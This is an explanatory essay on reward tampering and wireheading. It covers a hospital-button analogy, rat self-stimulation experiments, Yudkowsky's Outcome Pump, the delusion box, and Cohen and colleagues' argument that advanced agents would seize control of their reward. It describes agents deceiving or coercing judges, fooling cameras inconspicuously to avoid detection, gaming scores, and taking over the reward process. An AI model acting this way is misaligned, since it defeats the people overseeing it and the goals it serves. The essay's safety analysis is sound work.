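# Reward buttons that can be pressed without the goal being achieved

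## What it means to reward a button instead of a goal

A reward button is an event that stands in for a goal when someone uses rewards to direct a machine. Suppose a hospital tells a machine to cure a patient and lets it choose the drugs, doses and tests. A doctor visits each morning and, if the patient is well, presses a button that sends the machine its reward. The hospital wants a healthy patient, but the machine is rewarded for the button press. Usually the press comes with a recovery, but the machine may have a way to get the button pressed while the patient is still ill. Writers on AI safety have worried about this possibility for well over a decade.

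The intended goal is the state of the world that the hospital wants, in this case the patient's health. The button can be anything that triggers the reward, physical or not, such as a sensor reading, a passed test or a star rating. The judge is the person or program that should press the button only when the goal has been achieved. In this example, the judge is the doctor.

Hospitals and engineers would set things up this way because the doctor can recognise a well patient but cannot define one. Any list of vital signs she wrote down would count somebody dying on a ventilator with excellent numbers as well, and would exclude somebody living happily with a chronic illness. Engineers commonly have the same problem. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) says that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use imperfect measures that are easy to take. Steven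 Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, adds in *Reward button alignment* that the judge may need little expertise. Someone who promises to press a button once a machine has earned a billion dollars needs competent lawyers and accountants to check the money, but no particular skill at supervising machines. Byrnes still thinks the plan is terrible. Some proposals put ordinary users in the doctor's place. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes one in which users report how satisfied they are and those reports tune the machine's reward.

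In reinforcement learning, a family of training methods, reward is just a number. A program (the agent) acts, receives rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. The reward function is the rule or mechanism that turns what the sensors and the judge report into that number. Optimisation is the search for the course of action that scores highest. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) divide the method into two jobs, building an agent that is good at getting reward and building a process that supplies suitable rewards. They want a reward function that detects when a task is finished, and an agent that looks for an efficient way to finish it. If the designers could already write out the right steps, they might as well program them.

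The division works only if getting the most reward means doing the task. Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that a designer can arrange this, but Everitt and colleagues question that assumption. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task itself, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. In the hospital, the intended reward is 1 when the patient is well, and the observed reward is 1 when the button registers a press.

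### The inference from press to goal

Write B for "the button registers a press" and G for "the patient is well". The hospital relies on the rule "if B, then G", and in every case so far the rule has held. Write π for a course of action that the machine could follow. The failure needs an available π for which

P(B | π) is close to 1, while P(G | π) is low,

where P(B | π) is the probability of a press given that the machine follows π. A press that the machine can make near certain by its own choice of actions, whether or not the patient recovers, is a guaranteed press. A drug that cured everyone would also bring P(B | π) close to 1, and nobody would mind. The harm comes from the second probability.

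Some invented numbers show how far a good record can mislead. Under ordinary treatment, 60 patients in 100 recover, and the doctor presses for those 60 and for nobody else. Her record is perfect. Now let the machine find a mixture of painkillers and stimulants that makes almost anyone look well at the morning visit. She presses for 99 patients in 100, of whom 5 have recovered. The patients who are well and also earn a press cannot outnumber the patients who are well, so

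P(G | B, π) ≤ P(G | π) / P(B | π) = 0.05 / 0.99,

or about 5%. Under the old treatment a press meant a cure every time, and under the new one it means a cure about one time in twenty. Yet the new treatment brings in 99 rewards where the old one brought 60, and a program that selects treatments by counting presses will select it.

A longer record would not have helped. Six thousand correct presses are strong evidence about presses that come from ordinary treatment, because ordinary treatment produced all of them. An optimiser searches for whatever produces the most presses, which may be something no doctor ever tried, since no doctor was trying to make patients look well to another doctor. The rule "if B, then G" can be true of every past press and still be false of the presses an optimiser would choose. Teaching to the test is a mild form of this problem. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge*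 (2024) makes the comparison, describing a teacher who prepares pupils for the exam and neglects their broader education.

The word "available" matters as much as the probabilities. A program that can only pick one of five approved doses, none of which changes how a sick patient looks, has no such π, so the doctor's button works well for it. If the same program can also talk to the doctor, order drugs or reach the hospital network, it has more possible courses of action, even though the button is unchanged. We therefore can't certify a button as sound without knowing what the program can do. The same failure can occur in a system that doesn't learn, such as the Outcome Pump, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs.

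### Routes to a press without the goal

The machine can get the button pressed by manipulating the judge. It might mask the patient's symptoms, falsify the chart, or flatter or threaten the doctor until she presses. Byrnes suggests that a capable enough machine might try brainwashing the person at the button or kidnapping his children. The judge can also be a program, which can be fooled too. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In another of their examples, an agent earns reward for the diamonds its camera shows in a goal area, and it can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over the lens.

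The machine could also press the button itself, using a robot arm in the ward or a password that lets a program file the doctor's report. Sometimes the designers give the machine control of the button. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) studies a set-up in which a language model writes an answer, grades it between 0 and 1, and receives the grade as its reward, so a nonsense answer graded 1 earns the full reward.

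In the remaining route, nobody touches the button, but the machine makes a press register by changing the signal in the wire, the entry in the log or the program that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that the reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, and an agent might reach its code or output. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to set the score. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum.

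If the machine pressed the button itself or altered the log, the doctor can say that she didn't press it. But if the machine deceived her into pressing it, she will confirm that she pressed it and meant it, so comparing the log with her memory won't reveal the deception.

All of these are cases of reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with the process that produces it. Everitt and colleagues classify the cases by which part of the process the agent interferes with. Using fake diamonds to earn reward is tampering with the reward function's input, while rewriting the code is tampering with the function itself. Corrupting the human feedback that trains the function is called feedback tampering.

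### Specification gaming and honest mistakes

An agent can also score well in a way the designer did not want while every part of the scoring works as built. This is called specification gaming. A familiar example is OpenAI's agent for the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race and trained the agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

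The probabilities in the definition fit the boat as well as the hospital if B is a high score and G is a finished race, but the mechanism differs. The boat really did hit the targets, and the game counted them correctly, but the designers had attached the points to the wrong thing. In the hospital, the doctor's press is a report about the patient, and tampering corrupts or forges that report. Africa and Ting observe that gaming calls for a better-specified reward, while tampering with the measurement calls for a system whose agent does not control its own reward signal.

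The line between gaming the doctor's standard and deceiving her is not sharp. Suppose the machine prescribes a steroid that gives a failing patient one vigorous week, and the doctor sees real vigour and presses the button. It is unclear which of the two the machine has done. Everitt and colleagues meet the same difficulty with cameras. A robot can change what its camera sees by turning its head or by putting a picture in front of the lens, but only the second is tampering. Their answer is that every reading has an intended range of variation, and that tampering pushes it outside that range. The designer's intention determines where the range ends, rather than physics, so two people could watch the same robot and disagree about whether it tampered.

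A doctor can also press the button by honest mistake, as when she misses a slow tumour, without the machine having done anything to cause the error. If one press in fifty is wrong whatever the treatment, presses still track cures, and the treatment with the most presses is still the best one. Errors are dangerous when they cluster. If she reliably overlooks one kind of relapse, a treatment that steers patients towards that kind of relapse will collect presses, and the machine could find it by trial and error, without any deceit.

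### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

The idea behind "wireheading" goes back to rats in a laboratory at McGill University in the 1950s. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, recounts how Olds put a rat with an electrode in its brain in an open space and pressed a hand-held button to give it brief shocks. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock. Soon Olds could lead an animal almost anywhere by rewarding each step. He then starved a rat for 24 hours and placed it in a T-shaped maze with food at the end of both arms and a shock halfway down one of them. The rat learned to run to that point and stop there, and it never went on to the food.

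Olds and Peter Milner published the discovery as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). In the experiments that made it famous, which Olds describes in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958), the rat pressed a pedal in its box to send current to its own brain. With the electrode in the most responsive region, rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down when they had the pedal all day, so the effect depended on where the electrode was placed.

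AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, repeats the well-known claim that some rats pressed a pedal for brain stimulation until they died of hunger or thirst. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* (2015) refers to older studies in which rats chose stimulation over food to the point of starvation. The rats in the 2015 study received continuous current for up to six weeks and lost weight only temporarily. This is good evidence that the current alone does not destroy appetite, but weaker evidence about how rats behave when they must choose between pressing a pedal and eating.

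The word "wirehead" came later, from science fiction. People usually credit Larry Niven's 1969 novella about a man who starves with a current running into his brain. A reader in the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* searched that text and found only "current addiction", but found "wirehead" in a 1973 Niven story. Another reader remembered the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) but did not check, so the first use remains uncertain.

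In writing on AI, wireheading in the narrow sense is a form of reward tampering in which an agent directly controls its own reward signal. AISafety.info describes it as something reaching into the agent's head and turning up a counter. Authors disagree about how broadly to use the word. Africa and Ting apply it to any manipulation of the measurement process, and treat it as a subset of reward hacking, the common name for exploiting flaws in a reward. Yet their examples of ordinary reward hacking include a robot gripper that placed itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to hold the object, which looks like wireheading by their own definition. Everitt and colleagues say that reward tampering excludes gaming, and later call input tampering a specific type of gaming. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, allows the broadest sense, which covers any method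 that produces "counterfeit utility", a good feeling without the things people value.

In the hospital case, a machine that wants the doctor to press the button wants an event in the world. Byrnes holds that this is no more wireheading than a hungry person's wish to eat, although reward follows in both cases. By his usage, a machine that failed to achieve the goal but frightened the doctor into pressing the button would not be wireheading.

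## The wish-granting device and the button for a satisfied user

The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a pocket-sized device that resets time until its user gets the outcome he specified. If he specifies heads and then flips a coin, he sees heads. As far as anyone in the story can tell, the failed attempts never happen, so he notices only that he was lucky. The device can't break the laws of physics, and if he asks for something too unlikely, it fails mechanically before the outcome occurs.

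The user can also express preferences by degree. A rule called the future function gives each outcome a reset probability, the chance that the device resets time when that outcome occurs. In Yudkowsky's example of a coin flip, heads has a reset probability of 99% and tails has one of 1%. The coin lands heads and tails equally often, but the device leaves in place only 1 in 100 heads, compared with 99 in 100 tails. Each reset returns the user to the same flip, so the odds are 99 to 1 that he finally sees tails.

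The same reasoning covers any set of outcomes. Write p(h) for the ordinary chance of a history h, meaning its chance if nobody had switched the device on, and r(h) for its reset probability. The user's chance of ending up in h is then proportional to

p(h) × [1 − r(h)].

A history can survive because it was likely anyway or because the future function gives it a lower reset probability. Yudkowsky also describes a machine that pays out money, with a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The larger sum is ten times as likely to survive a reset. But if the machine ordinarily pays $10 a thousand times as often as $100, the user will get $10 about a hundred times as often as $100.

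### The burning building and the regret button

In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. The device doesn't understand English, but it has pattern-matching software and scanners that cover the surroundings. He holds up a photograph of his mother's head and shoulders, and the software picks out the rest of her body. He ties the future function to her distance from the centre of the building, so that the reset probability falls as she gets farther away. When he presses Enter, the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, which increases her distance from the building very quickly.

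The device has a safeguard called the Emergency Regret Button. Every future function assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to any history in which the user presses the button, so the device should almost never do anything that upsets him enough to press it. He can't remember ever pressing it. After the explosion, he has barely started to reach for the button when a burning beam falls and kills him.

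The formula makes an accident like the beam likely, so it is more than bad luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user lives to press the regret button in 999 explosions out of 1,000, and that debris kills him first in the other one. Suppose also that each press has a 99.9999% chance of causing a reset. Each of the 999 histories in which he presses then keeps a millionth of its weight, for a total of about 0.001, while the history in which he dies keeps its full weight of 1. About 99.9% of the explosions that are not reset therefore kill the user.

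The regret button cuts the total weight of explosions about a thousandfold, which might be enough to make an ordinary rescue the more likely outcome. But it removes only the disasters that leave someone able to press it. The user also shouldn't be reassured by never having pressed it. The device resets nearly every history in which he does, so he would remember no presses however dangerous the device was.

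Ruling out explosions doesn't solve the problem. When Yudkowsky adds a rule against scattering the building materials, the mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user can keep adding exceptions until the list contains his judgment of every possible course of events. A human rescuer needs no such list, because blowing up the building would never occur to her. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with some early biologists, who expected selection for small populations to make animals restrain their breeding because they had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. When experimenters enforced that selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females.

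The user wants his mother to be unburned and untraumatised as well as alive. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but not the death of a stranger, and he may not know whether he would accept a convicted murderer's death. Yudkowsky grants that the Kolmogorov complexity of a person's judgements (the length of the shortest message that would reproduce them) is finite, but he doesn't think it is small. He concludes that no safe wish is smaller than an entire human morality.

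In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky rejected many readers' interpretation of the story as a prediction that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand what people want. He points out that the device isn't an AI, and says his point is about how much information a system's goal has to contain, however much the system knows. In a comment from the same year, he guesses a few tens of thousands of bits, but commits only to a figure between a hundred and a billion.

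### Letting the user press when satisfied

Like the doctor in the hospital, the user can recognise a good outcome even if he can't define it. Several readers therefore proposed that he specify a single event, that he presses a button once he is satisfied, and let the device reset any history in which the button isn't pressed.

One commenter under Yudkowsky's post would remove everything from the device except the regret button and leave that on by default, so that the device assumes the user regrets the outcome until he enters a long password. A falling object might hit a button, but it is very unlikely to type a long password. The commenter concedes that the user's brain might spontaneously rewire itself so that he hates his mother and types the password over her body, but thinks a proper rescue is far more likely.

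Under another proposal, a person with the user's DNA, in a body physically continuous with his, must place a note on the device within a year saying that the outcome is good enough and what it is worth to him in dollars. These conditions exclude an impostor but not the possibility raised in one reply, "Genie takes over your body", since the DNA and body would still be the user's. The dollar figure adds another problem if the device favours larger sums, because a user in a manic episode may write a bigger number than one whose mother has just been rescued by a firefighter.

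A third commenter suggests that, if the genie can foresee the results of its actions, the user could ask for any course of events in which he says thank you without being coerced. The reply is that someone would then have to define coercion, which is an enormous job. A rule against altering the user's brain except through his senses would be a good start, but it would still allow the genie to convince him, with an overpowering argument, that he never wanted his mother to live.

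In a 2010–2011 thread for new members of LessWrong, a discussion forum, quinesie proposed a similar design with an "Accept Outcome" button. The device resets the universe whenever a set period passes without a press. The AI counterpart would show a person its predicted outcome and wait for approval before acting. Other members quickly found ways the button could be pressed without a satisfied user. Something could fall on it, such as a brick from a building that has collapsed on the user. If the button is a state in a computer, a cosmic ray could flip the bit. A machine could also turn everyone into drooling idiots who blissfully press the button all day.

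One member asked what would happen if the device killed the user and destroyed itself. quinesie answered that it depends on how the time machine works. If time resets unless a message arrives from the future to prevent it, a destroyed device sends no message and that history disappears. If the device has to do something to cause a reset, its destruction leaves the user dead. The satisfaction button therefore needs time to reset by default.

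The most careful version proposed under Yudkowsky's post has a keypad, a code and a random source that can also trigger acceptance. Its author admits that the user might still enter the code because of a very odd stroke, or because an opponent of the device holds a gun to his head. A related proposal adds medical monitors that block the signal if the user has a stroke, and vibration sensors that block it after an earthquake. These would help, but any monitor can fail, and a stroke could still trigger acceptance if the medical monitor was broken at the time.

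The satisfaction button fixes the fault that killed the user in the story. With the regret button, the device accepts any outcome unless the user presses, even if he can't press because he is dead, unconscious or pinned under a beam. With the satisfaction button, the device discards any history without a press, including those in which the user dies before pressing, unless something else presses for him. But it keeps every history with a press, even if the user who pressed was frightened or deluded rather than satisfied.

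Even a satisfied user can judge only what he has seen. A commenter imagines a dam bursting upriver. The flood carries the mother out of the building, possibly alive, and puts out the fire, but it also destroys a town ten miles downstream. The user might well press the button as soon as he saw her. Waiting a day and reading the news first would reveal some of these harms, but a longer wait also leaves more time for a stroke, a gunman or a falling brick to cause the press instead.

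### Which route to the press is likeliest?

The device doesn't want anybody to press the button. It makes no plans, and it has no picture of the user that it could use to deceive him. It discards the histories that lack a press, and the remaining histories keep their ordinary proportions. Let g be the ordinary chance of a rescue, assuming that a rescue always leads to a press, and let f be the combined chance of all the presses that come without one. Then

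P(rescue | press) = g / (g + f).

Only the ratio of g to f matters, which is easy to miss because people normally ignore events as rare as a flipped bit. quinesie argued for ignoring them in the AI counterpart, a program that only models the world, because nobody blames cosmic rays when tracking down an ordinary computer error. That is sensible for ordinary errors, since nearly all of them have more common causes. But the Outcome Pump discards the outcomes in which neither a rescue nor a flipped bit occurs, so a flipped bit is negligible there only if it is much rarer than a rescue.

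The outcome depends heavily on this. Suppose the mother's chance of rescue is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that the user's finger twitches on a plain button is 1 in 1,000. Then P(rescue | press) is 0.0001 / 0.0011, or about 9%. The user's finger probably twitches, and his mother dies in the fire as she would have without the device.

Now he replaces the button with a keypad and a long code. The chance of accidental entry falls to 1 in a billion, and the largest remaining danger is that he enters the code because he is deluded or because someone forces him to, which has a chance of 1 in a million. P(rescue | press) rises to about 99%, even though the rescue had only one chance in 10,000. He gets this result without describing his mother, the building or anything he values.

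But suppose the fire is so bad that a rescue is itself a one-in-a-billion event. With the same keypad, P(rescue | press) is then about 0.1%. In almost every surviving history, the user presses the button because he has lost his mind or has a gun to his head, and his mother is dead.

The code has made this last case worse. With the plain button, the outcome would have been a harmless twitch about 99.9% of the time. The user made that false press nearly impossible but did nothing to prevent the harmful ones. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post recalls a story with the same feature, about a chemical that must, through some trick of time travel, end up soaked in water. Another identifies the chemical as Isaac Asimov's thiotimoline. A person could use it to rescue his mother by wetting it only if she got out, at some risk that a hurricane would form and wet it first. Its effects were usually modest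 because some fairly ordinary event could supply the water, and it could do real damage only if someone locked it in a very strong safe.

A die can restore the harmless false press. Under this proposal, the user also presses the button if he rolls a fixed number of sixes in a row. The chance of rolling six in a row is 1 in 46,656, so the resets are far more likely to end with a run of sixes than with a delusion. When the die leads to the press, the user loses his mother in the ordinary way but keeps his sanity. The table shows how often each kind of history survives, using the keypad and the invented chances above.

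| Ordinary chance of rescue | Rule for the die | Rescue | Press because of the die | Accidental, deluded or coerced press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | No die | 99% | None | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Six sixes | 82% | 17.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Eight sixes | 98.4% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | No die | 0.1% | None | 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | Six sixes | 0.004% | 95.5% | 4.5% |
| 1 in a billion | Eight sixes | 0.06% | 37% | 63% |

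The die protects the user from the worst histories, but it can't make a hopeless rescue likely. When a rescue is possible, the die lowers its probability from 99% to 82%. Requiring eight sixes would recover most of that loss but leave the user badly exposed in the hopeless fire. Ideally, rolling the required sixes should be more likely than all the harmful presses combined and less likely than the rescue. If the rescue is less likely than the harmful presses, no number of sixes meets both conditions.

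The user could get the same protection without a die if the device reset only 46,655 in every 46,656 histories without a press. The remaining histories would carry the same weight as six sixes. Mechanical failure has a similar effect. If the device had a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking down, the user in the billion-to-one case would end up with a broken device and an ordinary fire about 91% of the time. That may be why Yudkowsky's device is safest when someone asks it for something nearly impossible, provided that the device is more likely to fail than its user.

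The satisfaction button is therefore reliable only while a rescue is more likely than the combined chance of every way the button could be pressed without one. For 99% reliability, a rescue must be at least 99 times as likely. The user may have no way to check this. He can estimate how often people survive fires, but he has little basis for estimating how often a man in his position has the exact delusion that would make him enter the code.

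### Were the scanners to blame?

Some readers think the story makes wishing look dangerous by giving the user a bad way to wish. The commenter who proposed the keypad says the scanners mislead readers into working out how to specify the mother's movements. Without them, nobody would have thought of measuring her distance from the building, and the user would have needed only a button.

Another commenter defends even the distance measure, if the user applies it gently, because firefighters bring people out of burning buildings much more often than explosions throw them out. The user could tell the device never to reset if his mother is more than 100 metres away after 20 minutes, and to reset with probability 0.999 otherwise. If, for illustration, a rescue has a 1 in 100 chance and an explosion that throws her that far has a 1 in 10 million chance, she gets out safely about 91% of the time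 and stays inside about 9% of the time, and the explosion happens less than once in 100,000 times. The commenter expects trouble only if the user is too demanding, for instance if he wants her 100 metres away within five seconds and sets the reset probability at 0.999999. Yudkowsky's user was demanding in a different way. His future function kept improving with distance, so it could rate his mother's body being thrown over the rooftops above her being alive across the street.

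This defence assumes that the device would produce outcomes at their ordinary frequencies, which other commenters doubt. The world may be close to deterministic over five minutes. If so, attempts differ only through tiny physical fluctuations, and the surviving histories will be those in which such a fluctuation makes a large difference. One commenter expects a little local heating to set off a chain reaction, much as in Yudkowsky's explosion, and thinks brains have too much redundancy to be affected so easily. But another considers both sensors and brains sensitive, so the device might corrupt its own readings, change the firefighters' minds about when to set out, or make the mother jump.

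The disagreement matters even more for the satisfaction button than for the distance measure, because the button depends on a brain and an electronic circuit. If brains are easily pushed into a deluded state, 1 in a million may be far too low an estimate for the chance of a deluded press, and the 99% in the table is far too high. Nobody can measure these chances, because the device is imaginary.

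The complaint about the scanners is fair for this fire. If a rescue was reasonably likely, a keypad would probably have saved the mother, and measuring distance instead caused her death. But the complaint does not refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim. In a 2024 exchange about whether a perfect judge would make the problem easier, he restated it as a warning against trying to express what one wants through crisp physical conditions on the world. A button press is also such a condition. It is better than distance from a building because the person who presses the button is normally a satisfied user, but the device checks only for the press.

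## Why an agent that can press the button has a reason to

The Outcome Pump gets a false press only by chance, and it can't search for an event that would make the user's finger twitch. A reinforcement learning agent that plans ahead can search for ways to get the button pressed, because it has a model of how its actions affect its reward and chooses the actions that the model predicts will earn the most. If the model predicts more reward from pressing the button itself than from curing the patient, the agent will press the button.

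Several researchers have argued this from explicit premises, so that a critic can say which premise is false. Their arguments cover agents that plan to maximise reward, and whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device, the delusion box, that every observation passes through before it reaches the agent. At each step the agent outputs an ordinary action and a program, and the box runs the program on the incoming observation. At first the program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that turns any observation into any other. The box represents all the ways a capable machine might alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

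The agents in the paper are mathematical ideals modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an agent that considers every world a computer program could generate and plans optimally across them. No computer could run such an agent, but it finds the best strategy available, so the result can't be blamed on a lack of intelligence. According to LessWrong (2020), Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

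Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. If the box exists, the agent can program it to replace every reward with a 1. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and r the average reward it expects from honest work. The comparison is deliberately unfavourable to the box. If there is no box, an attempt to use one counts as worth nothing, and honest work counts as worth a perfect 1. Even so, the agent will use the box once

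p > p × r + (1 − p), or equivalently p > 1 / (2 − r).

If honest work earns 0.7 a step, the threshold is about 77%. Ring and Orseau assume the agent has explored its world enough for p to be as high as the argument requires.

Their goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. It succeeds when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose honest work takes ten steps and the box needs three fake observations to show the goal as reached. Honest work is then worth 1/1024 and the box is worth p/8, so the agent uses the box if p is above 1/128, or about 0.8%. So giving the hospital's machine a definition of health instead of a reward wouldn't help if the definition referred only to what the machine observes.

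The prediction-seeking agent scores when it correctly predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to feed itself a constant signal, which is easier to predict than the world. Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box mostly alone, because it gains by ruling out possible worlds and can learn very little from observations it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent wouldn't suit the hospital, which wants a machine that cares about its patients for more than what their cases can teach it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) similarly objects that the design is too specialised for the many purposes people have in mind. It also notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments look formal but aren't complete proofs.

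The agents that use the box also differ in what they can still see. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite their view of the world, so they can no longer see it. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward and still sees everything else, so it could notice an engineer coming to unplug it. Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user, except that it can still reason.

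### A perfect judge and a camera

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent knows about the box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne proposed an account of how an agent would find out. Cohen goes through it premise by premise in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

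The thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The number is always right. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent isn't told how this setup works, so it has to learn from experience what its reward depends on.

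Two hypotheses fit that experience equally well. The box hypothesis is that reward equals the number the box displays, and the camera hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always agreed, so the agent can't tell from its record, however long, which hypothesis is true. An agent that believed the box hypothesis would try to improve the world, while one that believed the camera hypothesis would try to control what the camera records.

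The agent can settle the question by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, because the reward comes from the camera's picture, so the box hypothesis will no longer fit what the agent has observed. Cohen and Hutter, in an article for The Decoder, say the agent would then focus on the number its camera sees. Other hypotheses would also survive the test, such as that reward equals the number sent down the wire from the camera, but an agent that believed one of those wouldn't care about the world's welfare either.

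The magic box example removes the faults that people usually blame. The hospital's doctor can miss a tumour, and a boat-race score can reward the wrong thing, but the box is always accurate and measures exactly what everyone wants. The agent still has a reason to bypass it, so Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful choice of reward would prevent the problem. Any reward has to reach the agent through some physical process, which the agent may be able to interfere with.

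### When the test is worth its cost

An agent can test the camera hypothesis without believing it. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per step and 100 steps remain, for a total of 70. The agent could instead spend the next step holding up a paper marked "1". If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent earns 1 on that step and on each of the 99 that follow, for a total of 100. If the hypothesis is false, it earns nothing on that step and returns to work, for a total of 69.3.

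The test therefore gains 30 or loses 0.7. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability p, the test pays when

30p > 0.7(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 2.3%. Ring and Orseau's threshold for the same honest reward was 77%, partly because their calculation gives the agent no chance to try the box for a step and go back to work.

With n steps left and an honest reward of r a step, an agent should test the camera hypothesis only if it gives it a probability above r / [n(1 − r) + r]. When r is 0.7, this threshold is about 32% with five steps left and about two in a million with a million steps left. A higher honest reward raises the threshold. If r were 0.99, an agent with 100 steps left would need a probability of nearly 50%, because it would have very little to gain.

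### Six assumptions and their weak points

Cohen and his co-authors assume that a sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can. Cohen imagines an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what earns points. A critic can object that many trained programs just repeat whatever has earned reward, without forming hypotheses about its source. Cohen accepts this for narrow tasks, so his conclusion covers only machines that have to discover their goals as they go, which might exclude a program that only chooses doses.

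The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes giving up some reward for information when the information is worth more than the reward given up. Designers can build agents that don't do this, and Cohen has designed one. He has also worked on a pessimistic agent that judges each course of action by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts. In the example above, honest work brings in 70 whichever hypothesis is true, and the test might leave the agent with 69.3, so this pessimistic agent would never run the test. Cohen expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do value information unless someone makes a special effort to avoid it, but this forecast depends on what engineers choose to build and could be wrong.

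The argument would also fail if the agent found the box hypothesis overwhelmingly more plausible from the start. Cohen thinks a chess program probably would find the equivalent hypothesis more plausible, because "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a theory in which a computer on some planet simulates a chess game and evaluates the result. But a machine that needs to understand computers and cameras for its work already has most of the more complicated theory, so it has little to add.

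One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea suggests that, during training, somebody could hold a paper in front of the camera a few times and press another button to signal that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the camera hypothesis could be amended slightly to say that reward is whatever the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the other button. He leaves open whether enough tricks like this could make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignored it. This seems the least secure of the assumptions, because it depends on what the agent happens to find simple, which its designers may not know.

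Cohen also assumes that the agent can test its hypotheses without giving up much reward. A chess program has about twenty moves, and it is hard to see how any of them would reveal where its reward comes from. A robot in a laboratory has many more options, but somebody may be watching it. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the operators notice the paper and switch the robot off, so that it gets no reward after the test. The threshold in the example then rises from 2.3% to about 27.5%. If the chance of being caught is above about 30%, even an agent that is certain of the camera hypothesis would expect to lose reward by running the test.

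Careful supervision could therefore make the argument fail, at least for a while. Cohen answers that a brilliant agent will usually think of an experiment that it would lose little by trying. For example, it could smudge the lens so that 0.3 looked like 0.8. This would be less conspicuous than a sheet of paper, and the operators might take it for an accident.

The remaining assumptions concern power. Kulkarni (2022), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, summarises one of them, that an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that nobody can rule out with a theoretical argument. The relevant achievement here is lasting control over the reward. Kulkarni relays an example in which an agent with an internet connection sets up unnoticed helpers, and one of them buys, steals or builds a robot that replaces the operator and gives the agent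 high rewards.

The absence of an impossibility argument is weak evidence, because people can rarely rule out anything so loosely described. Cohen's interviewer points out that large, capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard, and accepts that the assumption fails for an agent with sufficiently restricted actions. But a machine needs much less power to get one false press than to keep control of the button for a million steps, so the hospital's machine might falsify today's chart even if it could never take over the world.

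Finally, Cohen assumes that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it could win. But a more capable agent can still lose if it starts at a large enough disadvantage, and people start out in control of the power stations and the off switch. People might also have equally advanced machines to help them. Cohen doubts that this would help, because those machines would also have a reason to secure their own rewards. The first agent could offer to secure rewards for all of them if they didn't interfere.

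He thinks the balance would be unstable if the designers rewarded one machine for thwarting another. He compares it to two people throwing basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, in the hope that the balls will collide every time. These replies depend on the defenders also being long-term reward maximisers. A defender that did not pursue reward would have no reason to take the offer.

### The path that creates the incentive

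Cohen's argument is partly about what an agent would come to believe. Everitt and colleagues mostly set beliefs aside and ask which features of a set-up could give an agent a reason to tamper. They use causal influence diagrams, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent rewards, and circles represent everything else that matters. A solid arrow runs from one item to another that it can affect. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward.

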